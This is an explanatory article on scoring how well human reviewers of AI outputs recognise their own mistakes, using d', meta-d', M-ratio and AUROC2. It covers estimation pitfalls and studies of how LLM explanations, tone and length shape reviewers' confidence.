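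The same correction works for simpler scores. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compares 17 measures, including versions of AUROC2 and gamma that divide the observed score by the one signal detection theory predicts, or subtract the predicted score from the observed one. In our example, an ideal observer with the assisted reviewer's d' and the same number of high ratings would have an AUROC2 of 0.63. The reviewer's 0.55 is 86% of that, which looks much better than an M-ratio of 0.43. The difference is mostly because useless ratings would still give an AUROC2 of 0.5, which is 79% of the ideal observer's score.

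The reviewer's M-ratio of 0.43 reflects a small difference in behaviour from the ideal observer, whose M-ratio is 1. The reviewer gave high confidence to 152 correct and 24 mistaken verdicts, while the ideal observer would have given it to about 156 and 20. Matching the ideal observer would have meant giving low confidence to about four more mistaken verdicts and high confidence to about four more correct ones. The assisted ratings are about ten times as probable with a meta-d' of 0.90 as with one of 2.07, which is decent evidence of a shortfall but hardly conclusive for a single reviewer.

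### Reading the scores together

Here are the results for the whole example.

| Score | Unassisted | Assisted | What an evaluator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 85% | How often the verdict is right |
| d' | 1.05 | 2.07 | How well verdicts separate wrong outputs from right ones |
| AUROC2 | 0.61 | 0.55 | How often a correct verdict has higher confidence than a mistaken one |
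| Meta-d' | 1.01 | 0.90 | How much the confidence ratings reveal about which verdicts are mistaken |
| Meta-d' − d' | −0.04 | −1.18 | How far the ratings fall short of the ideal, in units of d' |
| M-ratio | 0.96 | 0.43 | What fraction of the ideal the ratings reach |

With the assistant, the reviewer's accuracy rose, sensitivity (meta-d') barely changed, and efficiency (the M-ratio) more than halved. Someone could cite the M-ratio to claim that the assistant had badly damaged the reviewer's self-knowledge, or cite meta-d' to claim that it had done no harm, even though both scores were calculated correctly.

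Maniscalco and Lau describe almost exactly this case, with two observers who both have a meta-d' of 1, but the first has a d' of 1 and the second a d' of 2. They write that the two have equivalent metacognition in absolute terms, because their ratings distinguish correct judgments from mistaken ones equally well. In relative terms, the first observer's metacognition is better, because that observer has the same meta-d' with a lower d'.

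Whether sensitivity or efficiency matters more depends on the decision. A manager who wants to use confidence ratings to pick out verdicts for a second look needs absolute sensitivity, because the ratings have to separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones whatever the reviewer's d'. A researcher who wants to know whether reviewers' self-monitoring has kept pace with their improved performance needs efficiency. The assistant changed sensitivity little but efficiency a great deal. Fleming gives similar advice for psychology in general: sensitivity may be enough to establish whether people have any insight into their mistakes, but comparisons between conditions that differ in performance call for efficiency. Studies of AI assistance nearly always involve such a difference, because the assistance is meant to improve performance.

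The standard meta-d' model also requires a task with two kinds of item, two possible verdicts and a confidence rating. It therefore suits a reviewer who accepts or rejects outputs that are either right or wrong. For tasks with more than two possible answers, such as choosing among four diagnoses, Fleming suggests that AUROC2 may be preferable.

### Estimating the scores from limited data

Few organisations can collect hundreds of confidence ratings from each reviewer on outputs already known to be right or wrong. With fewer ratings, some cells of the table may be empty, and one person's meta-d' becomes unreliable. The traditional approach estimates a value for each person separately, then averages the values as if they were all equally reliable.

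Fleming's HMeta-d program uses hierarchical Bayesian estimation to analyse the whole group at once. It assumes that the logarithms of people's M-ratios follow a bell curve, and estimates the centre and width of that curve together with each person's own value. The less data a person has, the more the group's average influences their estimate. Fleming based the program's broad prior expectation on 167 earlier estimates from perception experiments. The program outputs a range of plausible values for the group, which is wider when data are scarce.

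Fleming tested the method on simulated groups of 20 people, each making between 20 and 400 judgments. Since the simulation set the true M-ratio in advance, any significant departure from it was a false positive. The traditional methods produced unacceptably many false positives with fewer than about 200 judgments per person, while the hierarchical method kept the rate acceptable with as few as about 50. At around 20 judgments per person and a high d', every method overestimated efficiency.

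*Contested science* (Said, Fischer and Anders, 2021) applied meta-d' to a task that is closer to reviewing AI output than most laboratory tests are. Its 354 participants read short summaries of scientific evidence, judged from memory which side each one supported, and stated how certain they were of each judgment. On average, d' was 1.64 and meta-d' 1.40 for summaries about nanotechnology, compared with 1.52 and 1.07 for summaries about climate change. Dividing average meta-d' by average d' gives rough efficiencies of 0.85 and 0.70, so participants seem to have known fairly well when they had misread a text.

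Each participant judged only eight summaries on nanotechnology and four on climate change, so Said and colleagues used the hierarchical method, which they note is reliable for group estimates. They then split participants into high and low scorers by individual meta-d' and compared how strongly prior beliefs influenced each group's reading. Four judgments per person are too few to distinguish participants well. Fleming also warns against using individual estimates from a hierarchical fit in a conventional significance test, because the estimates are not independent of one another. The group averages therefore deserve more weight than the comparison between high and low scorers.

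Existing software can do all of this fitting. Maniscalco's *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* provides the original MATLAB code and Python translations by colleagues, and recommends keeping the equal-spread assumption for most purposes. HMeta-d is free, but it too runs in MATLAB. Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026) present *metasignal*, a Python package that calculates all 17 of Rahnev's measures from a list of trials, and mention two alternatives, metadpy for Python and statConfR for R. In our example, the data would be 200 rows per condition, each recording whether the output was right, whether the reviewer accepted it and how confident the reviewer was in that verdict.

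Ranjan and colleagues simulate 800 judgments by an observer whose confidence depends on exactly the same evidence as the answers. The true M-ratio is therefore 1, but the package returns 0.955. Our unassisted reviewer's 0.96, from a quarter as many verdicts, is thus no evidence of a shortfall. The estimate also depends on the program. When Ranjan and colleagues ran the same data through the MATLAB and Python routines, meta-d' agreed almost perfectly overall but differed by up to about 0.14 for individual participants, because the two routines search for the best fit in different ways. Our reviewer's meta-d' fell by 0.11 with the assistant, so an evaluator who used one program for the first batch and another for the second could have seen a change that large from the software alone.

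## What distorts the scores

Most evaluations of reviewers will yield fewer mistakes, more varied outputs and less consistent ratings than the worked example. Each of these differences can change a score by more than the effect being studied.

### Performance and the general level of confidence

Rahnev tested how much the 17 scores depend on nuisance variables, which are features of a person's behaviour unrelated to self-monitoring. The data came from six experiments in which people made two-choice visual judgments and rated their confidence.

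Rahnev tested the effect of performance by comparing people's scores on harder and easier versions of the same task, and the effect of confidence by recoding each person's ratings in two ways. On a four-point scale, one recoding merges the two lowest levels and the other merges the two highest. The answers stay the same, but one version makes the person look more confident, so a score that doesn't depend on the general level of confidence should be the same for both. The table gives the average changes, measured in standard deviations.

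| Score | From harder to easier task | From lower to higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | +2.95 | −0.61 |
| Meta-d' | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| AUROC2 | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| AUROC2 divided by its predicted value | −0.39 | +0.09 |
| Meta-d' − d' | −0.58 | +0.43 |

The M-ratio removes most of the effect of task performance and slightly overcorrects. The difference score overcorrects more, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains why with an extreme case. Someone who picks confidence ratings at random has a meta-d' of about zero however good they are at the task, so their difference score is about −d' and falls as they get better at the task. Rahnev advises against using difference scores to correct for performance.

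*Measuring metacognitive performance* also found, across a large public collection of experiments, that the M-ratio falls slightly as d' rises. The slope was −0.08, far too shallow to explain a fall from 0.96 to 0.43 like the one in the worked example. The effect disappeared when the analysis used the logarithm of the M-ratio, but the slope steepened to −0.19 with hierarchical estimates. Hierarchical estimation, which works best with scarce data, may therefore be the method most affected by performance. This is a problem for studies of AI assistance, where d' usually differs between conditions.

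An AI explanation that made reviewers more confident about everything could raise their meta-d' and M-ratio a little without helping them notice any more mistakes. The worked example didn't show this effect, and meta-d' stayed at 1.01 wherever the reviewer drew the line for "high", because those ratings came from the model itself. Real people's ratings don't follow the model so closely. Rahnev suggests checking such results with meta-noise, which estimates how much random noise disturbs a person's confidence thresholds, because the general level of confidence affects meta-noise in the opposite direction.

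Rahnev found that leaning towards one answer had no significant effect on the scores, but only ten people took part in that experiment. Rahnev also excluded anyone who gave the same answer more than 85% of the time, because their scores can be unstable. The lenient reviewer from the first section accepts 93% of outputs when 5% are wrong, so Rahnev would have excluded them. The effect of leaning towards one answer is therefore largely unknown for reviewers of a mostly reliable AI.

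### Reviewers near chance

When an AI knows more than its reviewer, the reviewer may barely be able to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. Then d' is close to zero, and the M-ratio becomes unstable because it divides by d'.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 52 of 100 wrong outputs and 50 of 100 right ones, for a d' of 0.05. If the confidence ratings give a meta-d' of 0.3, as they easily could by chance, the M-ratio is 6. If the reviewer had accepted three more of the wrong outputs, d' would be −0.025, and the same meta-d' would give an M-ratio of −12. The standard error of d' for a batch this size is about 0.18, so sampling error alone could easily produce the change from 6 to −12.

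Some M-ratios look impossible even in favourable data. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that, among people with at least 400 judgments and a d' above 0.5, 2.4% had negative M-ratios and 4% had M-ratios above 1.5. In experiments with fewer than 200 judgments per person, the figures were 4% and 10%. The paper also simulated people taking the same test twice. At 60% accuracy, the two M-ratios correlated at only 0.2 with 250 judgments, and reaching 0.6 took around 1,000. At 80% accuracy, 400 to 600 judgments gave a correlation of about 0.8.

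In the same simulations, when confidence ratings were moderately noisy, the M-ratio fell towards zero as d' did, even with 10,000 judgments per person. A reviewer whose accuracy is near chance would therefore look worse at self-monitoring than one with equally noisy ratings and an easier task.

One remedy is to force extreme M-ratios into a plausible range, such as 0 to 1.6. This made the simulated scores more repeatable, but it also gives a plausible score to a reviewer whose M-ratio is undefined. Rahnev recommends choosing tasks with a d' above 1, or roughly 69% accuracy. That is good advice for a vision laboratory, but evaluators studying how people oversee an AI that outperforms them can't simply switch to easier outputs.

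When performance is very low, AUROC2, meta-d' and the difference score remain usable because none of them divides by d'. Rahnev advises checking an uncorrected score and a difference score together in this case, since performance affects them in opposite directions. Dividing AUROC2 by its predicted value is also safe, because that value never falls below 0.5.

Even an ideal observer at chance would only have an AUROC2 of 0.50, so a reviewer's 0.52 is no evidence of poor introspection.

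### Too few mistakes

The precision of AUROC2 depends mainly on whichever kind of verdict is rarer, which is usually the mistaken kind. Hanley and McNeil published the standard approximation in 1982, for radiologists' readings. If A is the area, n₁ the number of correct verdicts and n₂ the number of mistaken ones, the standard error is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)},

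where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random correct verdicts both have higher confidence than a random mistaken one. Q₂ approximates the chance that one correct verdict has higher confidence than two mistaken ones.

For an area of 0.6, Q₁ − A² is 0.069 and Q₂ − A² is 0.09. With 190 correct verdicts and 10 mistaken ones, the sum in square brackets is 0.24 + 12.96 + 0.81 = 14.01. Dividing by 1,900 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.086. With 150 correct verdicts and 50 mistaken ones, it is 0.045. The approximation is not symmetrical, and exchanging the roles of the two groups gives 0.097 and 0.048, so the standard errors are roughly 0.09 and 0.05. With ten mistakes, the 95% interval around 0.6 runs from about 0.42 to 0.78, which is too wide to show whether the reviewer's doubts are useful.

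Collecting more correct verdicts barely reduces the standard error. With 1,900 correct verdicts and the same ten mistakes, it falls only from 0.086 to 0.083, whereas ten more mistakes would lower it to 0.063. Even the worked example, with 60 mistakes in one condition and 30 in the other, had too few to establish much, because its fall in AUROC2 from 0.61 to 0.55 is about as large as the standard error of the difference.

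The mistakes may also be mostly false alarms, which matter less than misses. If the even-handed reviewer from the first section checks 100 outputs, five of which are wrong, they make 19 false alarms and one miss on average. Their AUROC2 would reflect almost entirely whether they doubt their unnecessary rejections. An evaluator who looked only at acceptances would have a single miss to compare with 76 correct acceptances.

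Seeding more errors is the obvious remedy. If half of the 100 outputs were wrong, the same reviewer would produce ten misses and ten false alarms. But this makes the test less realistic, since reviewers who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

AUROC2 is undefined for a person who gets every question right or every question wrong, because there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave 704 people in five groups a six-question test on fractions, without AI help, and asked for a confidence rating after each answer. Many got all six right or all six wrong, so AUROC2 could be calculated for only 401 of them, including 82 of the 146 people in the control group, who had also practised without AI.

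These exclusions removed the strongest and weakest people rather than a random subset. The control group answered 65% of questions correctly. If everyone in it had been equally able, at most about 8% would have got all six right or all six wrong, but 44% did. The group with the lowest test results also lost fewer of its members (35%) than the other four (44% to 46%). Maier and colleagues had assigned people to groups at random, but after the exclusions, random assignment no longer fully ensures that the groups are comparable.

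The scores that remained were very noisy. With three right answers and three wrong ones, random ratings would give AUROC2 a standard deviation of about 0.25 between people. With five right and one wrong, it would be about 0.34. The observed standard deviations were between 0.27 and 0.30, so most of the variation between people could be chance.

The same problem would arise with reviewers on short batches. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 verdicts, and the evaluator would then have no score for the reviewers who did best.

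### Measuring the same person twice

One of Rahnev's two reliability checks compared scores from a person's odd-numbered and even-numbered judgments. The correlation across people, averaged over the 17 measures, was 0.42 with 50 judgments in each half, 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200.

Scores from different days agreed much less well. The data came from 70 people who made judgments about letters on six days. In the table, 1 would mean that each person's score was the same every day. The right-hand column shows the most stable of the 17 measures, a simple one that subtracts average confidence in mistaken judgments from average confidence in correct ones.

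| Judgments per day | M-ratio | Difference in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The simple measure may be stable because it partly reflects d', which was itself stable, at 0.84 with 400 judgments. Average confidence was even more stable, above 0.86 however few judgments Rahnev used. People evidently differ in a lasting way in how confident they are, but it's much harder to show that they differ in how informative their confidence is. Only one dataset allowed this test, though a smaller study of the M-ratio had a similar result. Until there is better evidence, no organisation should use one day's M-ratio to decide which reviewers may work unsupervised.

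Comparing the same reviewers with and without AI help takes fewer judgments than comparing different reviewers. Reliability is low partly because people's scores are similar, which doesn't matter when each person is compared only with themselves. These comparisons depend instead on how large a real change is relative to the noise. Rahnev tested this by changing 2% of confidence ratings by one point each, lowering them for correct judgments and raising them for mistaken ones. In one dataset, this reduced meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98. Scores also vary by chance from one set of judgments to the next. Across all 17 measures, the average drop was half a standard deviation of that variation with sets of 100 judgments, and about one standard deviation with sets of 400. Rahnev recommends at least 100 judgments per person for comparisons within people and ideally 400 for comparisons between them.

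The format of the question may matter as much as the number of judgments. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, the M-ratio's reliability averaged 0.83 in experiments that collected the answer and the confidence rating in one response, and 0.51 in those that asked for confidence afterwards. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish that the format caused the gap. A reviewer could give a single response on a scale from "certainly reject" to "certainly accept". If the scale marks where acceptance begins, the evaluator doesn't have to assume it begins at 50%.

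### Easy and hard outputs in one batch

Mixing easy and hard outputs can inflate AUROC2. Suppose a batch has 100 outputs that are trivially easy to check and 100 that are impossible to check. The reviewer gets all the easy ones right with high confidence, and guesses at the rest with low confidence, getting half of them right. Accuracy is 75% and AUROC2 is 0.83, which is higher than the 0.81 an ideal observer would reach with 85% accuracy on outputs of equal difficulty. Yet the reviewer can only tell which outputs are hard, not which of their verdicts on those outputs are wrong.

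Rahnev and Fleming (2019) measured a milder form of this effect in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*. They reanalysed data from 31 people who judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast, while software kept adjusting the contrast to hold accuracy near 71%. They calculated each person's scores from the most common contrast level alone, then from all levels together. Including all levels hardly changed d', but it raised AUROC2 by 0.034, meta-d' by 0.24 and the M-ratio by 0.18. The increase was larger for people who had seen a wider range of contrasts, and it persisted when Rahnev and Fleming equalised the number of judgments.

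Mixing easy and hard items can inflate scores for how well people know when they are wrong, an effect called metacognitive inflation. The recommended fix is to use one level of difficulty, or to score each level separately and average the results. AI outputs vary far more than the contrast patches used in vision experiments, so an evaluator will usually have to group them into rough bands of difficulty, each with enough mistakes to score.

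For oversight, though, the inflation may not be an error. Rahnev and Fleming wanted to measure a person's underlying ability, which a mixture of difficulties obscures. But a manager who wants to send doubtful verdicts for a second look benefits from a reviewer who recognises hard cases, and a score from a mixed batch includes that benefit. The score will carry over to real work only if the mixture of difficulties there is similar.

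The distortion is more serious when an AI assistant changes the mix of easy and hard outputs. If the assistant makes half of the outputs easy to judge and leaves the rest as hard as before, the range of difficulty widens. Sensitivity can then rise even though reviewers are no better at noticing their mistakes on the outputs that are still hard. Using the same outputs with and without the assistant doesn't prevent this, but scoring each difficulty band separately would reveal it.

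### Pooled ratings, coarse scales and faulty answer keys

Pooling verdicts from several reviewers, a way to get around having few mistakes per person, can make AUROC2 reflect differences between reviewers rather than how well each one recognizes their own mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each give 100 verdicts. One always writes "90% sure" and the other always writes "60% sure", so neither gives any sign of which verdicts are mistaken, and each has an AUROC2 of 0.50. If the first is right 90% of the time and the second 60%, the pooled AUROC2 is 0.70. If their accuracies are swapped, it is 0.30.

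Ranjan and colleagues advise calculating scores for each person before analysing the group. When individual scores are too noisy, the hierarchical method works better than pooling. The pooled figure is useful if a manager plans to apply one cut-off to the whole team, such as rechecking every verdict given with less than 70% confidence, because differences between reviewers will then affect which verdicts get rechecked.

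Reviewers may also leave much of a scale unused. One of Rahnev's datasets had 11 confidence levels, from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct", but people chose the lowest six so rarely that Rahnev merged them into one. This makes sense, since someone who thinks their answer is probably wrong would normally have given the other one. A scale that starts at "guessing" leaves fewer levels unused.

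A reviewer whose ratings all fall between 90% and 100% can still score well on AUROC2 if the order of those ratings is informative, but rounding them to the nearest 10% could erase that order. AUROC2 can use continuous ratings directly, but meta-d' requires the evaluator to group them, and it is unclear how much information is lost as a result. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found slightly better reliability with more rating levels, but no difference between continuous and discrete scales. A moderately fine scale seems sufficient if people use its different levels.

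Even good ratings will give misleading scores if the evaluator is wrong about which verdicts are correct. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compared how well four language models' internal confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The automatic marking had missed many correct answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of the answers human markers considered correct from one model and 26% from another. After Cacioli repaired the marking, one model's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, while its AUROC2 fell from 0.855 to 0.792. An earlier finding that the more accurate models had less informative confidence no longer held.

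If the evaluator has overlooked an error in an AI output, a human reviewer who confidently rejects that output will appear to be confidently wrong. Planting errors deliberately doesn't solve this, because the outputs assumed to be correct may contain errors that nobody planted.

### Reviews without a two-way verdict

Meta-d' requires a two-way verdict, which some reviews don't collect. For example, people may only rate how likely each AI output is to be right. An evaluator can still fit the data to this form by treating the output's correctness as the thing to detect and a high or low rating as the verdict, but Cacioli argues that the resulting M-ratio is close to 1 by construction.

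In a hypothetical example, a reviewer's ratings follow normal curves with equal spread for right and wrong outputs, and the evaluator places three cut-offs on those ratings.

| Cut-off | Right outputs rated above it | Wrong outputs rated above it | d' from this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93% | 69% | 1.0 |
| Middle | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| High | 31% | 7% | 1.0 |

The middle cut-off gives the verdicts used to calculate d', and the outer two give the confidence levels used to calculate meta-d'. Because all three cut-offs are applied to the same two curves, the M-ratio is 1 whether the reviewer monitors their own judgment well or badly. It departs from 1 if the curves have different spreads, but that doesn't reflect self-monitoring either. Cacioli published M-ratios of this kind for language models answering open questions, and later withdrew them. Ranking the models by M-ratio gave almost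 the same order as ranking them by the ratio of the two spreads (rank correlation 0.95).

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* takes a milder view than Cacioli, arguing that relabelling answers as correct or incorrect is possible in practice but may break the measure's assumptions. Cacioli's argument is more convincing when the evaluator has split a single rating into a verdict and a confidence level. A verdict that the rater gave separately can draw on evidence that the confidence rating doesn't reflect, and the M-ratio is meant to detect that loss. There is no such loss to detect when the evaluator supplied the verdict.

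When a review collects only confidence ratings, the ordinary ROC area is the appropriate score, and an M-ratio of 0.96 would not indicate good self-monitoring. An M-ratio is also suspect when it comes from probabilities that an evaluator has split at 50%, unless that is the reviewer's own threshold.

Multiple-choice tasks involve a real decision, but among more than two options. Besides AUROC2, an evaluator could use a measure that Cacioli takes from information theory. It measures the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence rating removes, and it doesn't assume normal curves or a particular number of options.

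In the worked example, this share is 3.4% for the unassisted reviewer and 1.1% for the assisted one. Random ratings would also produce a positive share, averaging about 0.6% for the assisted reviewer, so Cacioli shuffles the ratings many times and subtracts the average result. The measure adjusts for how often answers are correct, but not for how informative an ideal observer's ratings would be at the same level of skill, so it can't replace the M-ratio. It ranked Cacioli's four language models in the same order as AUROC2.

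## How an AI's wording and explanations change reviewers' confidence

The distortions in the previous section arise when an evaluator collects and scores the ratings. The AI's output can also change the ratings themselves, because the way an answer is written can make a reviewer more confident without giving them any evidence about whether it is right.

Reviewers who know the subject can check an answer against their knowledge, but others have to rely on cues. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a study of explanations and self-assessment, reviews the psychological account of how people judge their own thinking, in which confidence rises when a solution feels fluent and coherent and falls when something conflicts or surprises. An AI's text offers similar cues, such as smooth prose, a long explanation or a confident tone.

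A cue helps reviewers only if it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose half of an AI's answers are right, and it produces a convincing explanation for 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. After a convincing explanation, the chance that the answer is right is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. A reviewer who becomes 80% confident after reading one is overconfident, because the explanation provides almost no information about whether the answer is right. An unconvincing explanation is more useful, since it lowers the chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or 33%, but only 7.5% of the answers come with one.

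### What readers can tell from an ordinary explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much readers learn from such explanations. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and stated the probability that each answer was right. This is design (a) from the first section, so the area under the curve (AUC) measures error detection. Of the participants, 122 saw the model's ordinary explanation with each answer, and the other 179 saw explanations with altered wording.

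GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) answered multiple-choice questions at high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini (2024) answered trivia questions. The researchers compared participants' ratings with each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

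The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping the ratings into bands.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, readers when tone matched internal confidence (simulated) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
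| Calibration error, model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, readers when tone matched internal confidence (simulated) | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows the discrimination gap, and the corresponding difference in calibration error the calibration gap. For GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap is almost zero, but the discrimination gap is the widest of the three. Readers' overall confidence in its answers was roughly right, but they had little idea which ones were correct.

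One person's AUC from 40 ratings has a standard error of about 0.09, but averaging over roughly 40 people reduces it to about 0.014, so readers did slightly better than chance. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the paper's printed formula gives ties no credit instead of the usual half. If the researchers applied the formula literally, people who often repeated round numbers scored too low.

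For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave the model its own answer and asked it to explain that answer, so it produced a justification whether the answer was right or wrong. This helps explain why readers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers who knew the subject could have spotted a bad justification, but most didn't know it. Even those who rated their own expertise above 50% had an AUC of only 0.60 on GPT-3.5's answers, against 0.58 for the rest, with no evidence of a real difference.

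### Length and tone

In the second experiment, each answer came with one of nine kinds of explanation, which combined three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest kind, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the expression of certainty.

Readers' confidence closely followed the AI's tone. They were also more confident after longer explanations, but the extra words didn't help them find errors. Average AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to AUC as if it did.

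Both figures are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 for ordinary explanations. The researchers varied tone independently of whether the answer was right, so readers who relied on tone added noise to their ratings.

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if tone followed the model's internal confidence. They set two thresholds, so that answers with low internal confidence got "I am not sure" and those with high internal confidence got "I am sure". They kept only the ratings where the participant had happened to see the tone this rule would have chosen. In those ratings, AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, closing between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap.

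This was a simulation, because no participant used a system that followed the rule. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, so a little over half of the gain over 0.59 remained. Another 81 people saw explanations that the models had rewritten in different tones, and the same selection method gave similar results.

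Changing an explanation's tone could also change its content. In one published example, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to say briefly why it was not sure of answer A, which was correct. The model did so but added that the correct answer was D. Some of the effect of an unsure tone may therefore come from explanations that argue against the answer.

Better discrimination did not make participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A participant who doubted the model's answer still had to choose among three others, so the doubt would be more useful to a reviewer who could pass the question to someone else.

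An AI's stated confidence can make people more accurate when the AI has information they lack and they would otherwise ignore its advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered, saw advice from a scripted "AI" that was right half the time, and could then change their answer. The advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the labels fitted it (high when right, low when wrong), and by two points when the labels were reversed.

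Participants saw both kinds of label mixed together and could not tell which to trust, so they presumably used both the same way. The 20-point gain is close to a best case, because the labels in that group were never wrong. The two groups also contained different puzzles, which may explain part of the difference.

### Whether tone and length track correctness in newer models

No real AI can offer labels as good as those, because it has to rely on the model's own confidence to tell which answers are doubtful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that published AUCs for separating right from wrong answers to factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, and the three models in the table fall in the same range. Even if an AI's tone reflected its confidence perfectly, a reader with no other information could not separate right from wrong answers better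 than the model's confidence does.

A model's stated confidence may be much less informative than its internal confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated. Several scored worse than a calibrated random guesser despite reasonable accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that, for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either gave no useful information about correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a reviewer who saw "90% sure" would have learned more about which model had answered than about whether the answer was right. The study used a single, unusual task, so this result may not extend to others.

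*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that developers could make models' stated confidence better match their accuracy. In models with seven to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the researchers found a usable internal estimate of accuracy that was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. They substantially reduced calibration error by adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate.

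Readers who judge answers by their length may trust the wrong ones more. Participants in the Steyvers experiment trusted longer explanations more, but *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that models' incorrect answers tended to be longer than their correct ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that output length alone separated right from wrong answers to one set of competition mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.965, because length tracked the problems' difficulty. The same paper found that length transferred less well between tasks than any other signal it tested, so reviewers can't simply learn to distrust long answers.

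### Experiments from 2026

Several recent experiments tested how people react to newer models' explanations, though none used a model released in 2026. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, most closely reproduced the situation of a reviewer who cannot check the answer. They showed high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct verdict. Each of five groups of 25 people saw different material alongside the answers. The values of d' and c below, and the acceptance rates for wrong answers, are calculated from the published results.

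| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The d' column shows that the full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones just as well as the arguments for and against did. It therefore doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped. The full reasoning also shifted the criterion, making people readier to accept everything, including wrong answers, while the two-sided arguments left their overall readiness to accept unchanged. That is a good reason to prefer two-sided arguments where a missed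 error would do serious harm. But with about 200 verdicts per group, the difference between two d' values has a standard error of about 0.25, so even the gain over showing nothing could be chance.

Explanations can also fail to help people who have relevant information of their own. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. All of them saw the person's details and GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive styles made people worse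 at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar mismatch when 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small study, used the newest model in these experiments, GPT-5. Twenty-four professionals judged 15 of its answers to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the final conclusion but not the reasoning before it. A careful reader could have noticed that the conclusion no longer followed, but participants rejected only an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when they were short, 54% when they were medium-length and 31% when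 they were long.

Friedman and colleagues interpret this as a possible advantage for medium-length explanations. But there were only seven wrong outputs, two or three in each of the three length bands, so the difference may come from the particular questions. The low detection rate is more informative, because the explanations here did contain evidence of the error and most readers missed it at two of the three lengths.

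### Confidence that rises whether or not the AI is right

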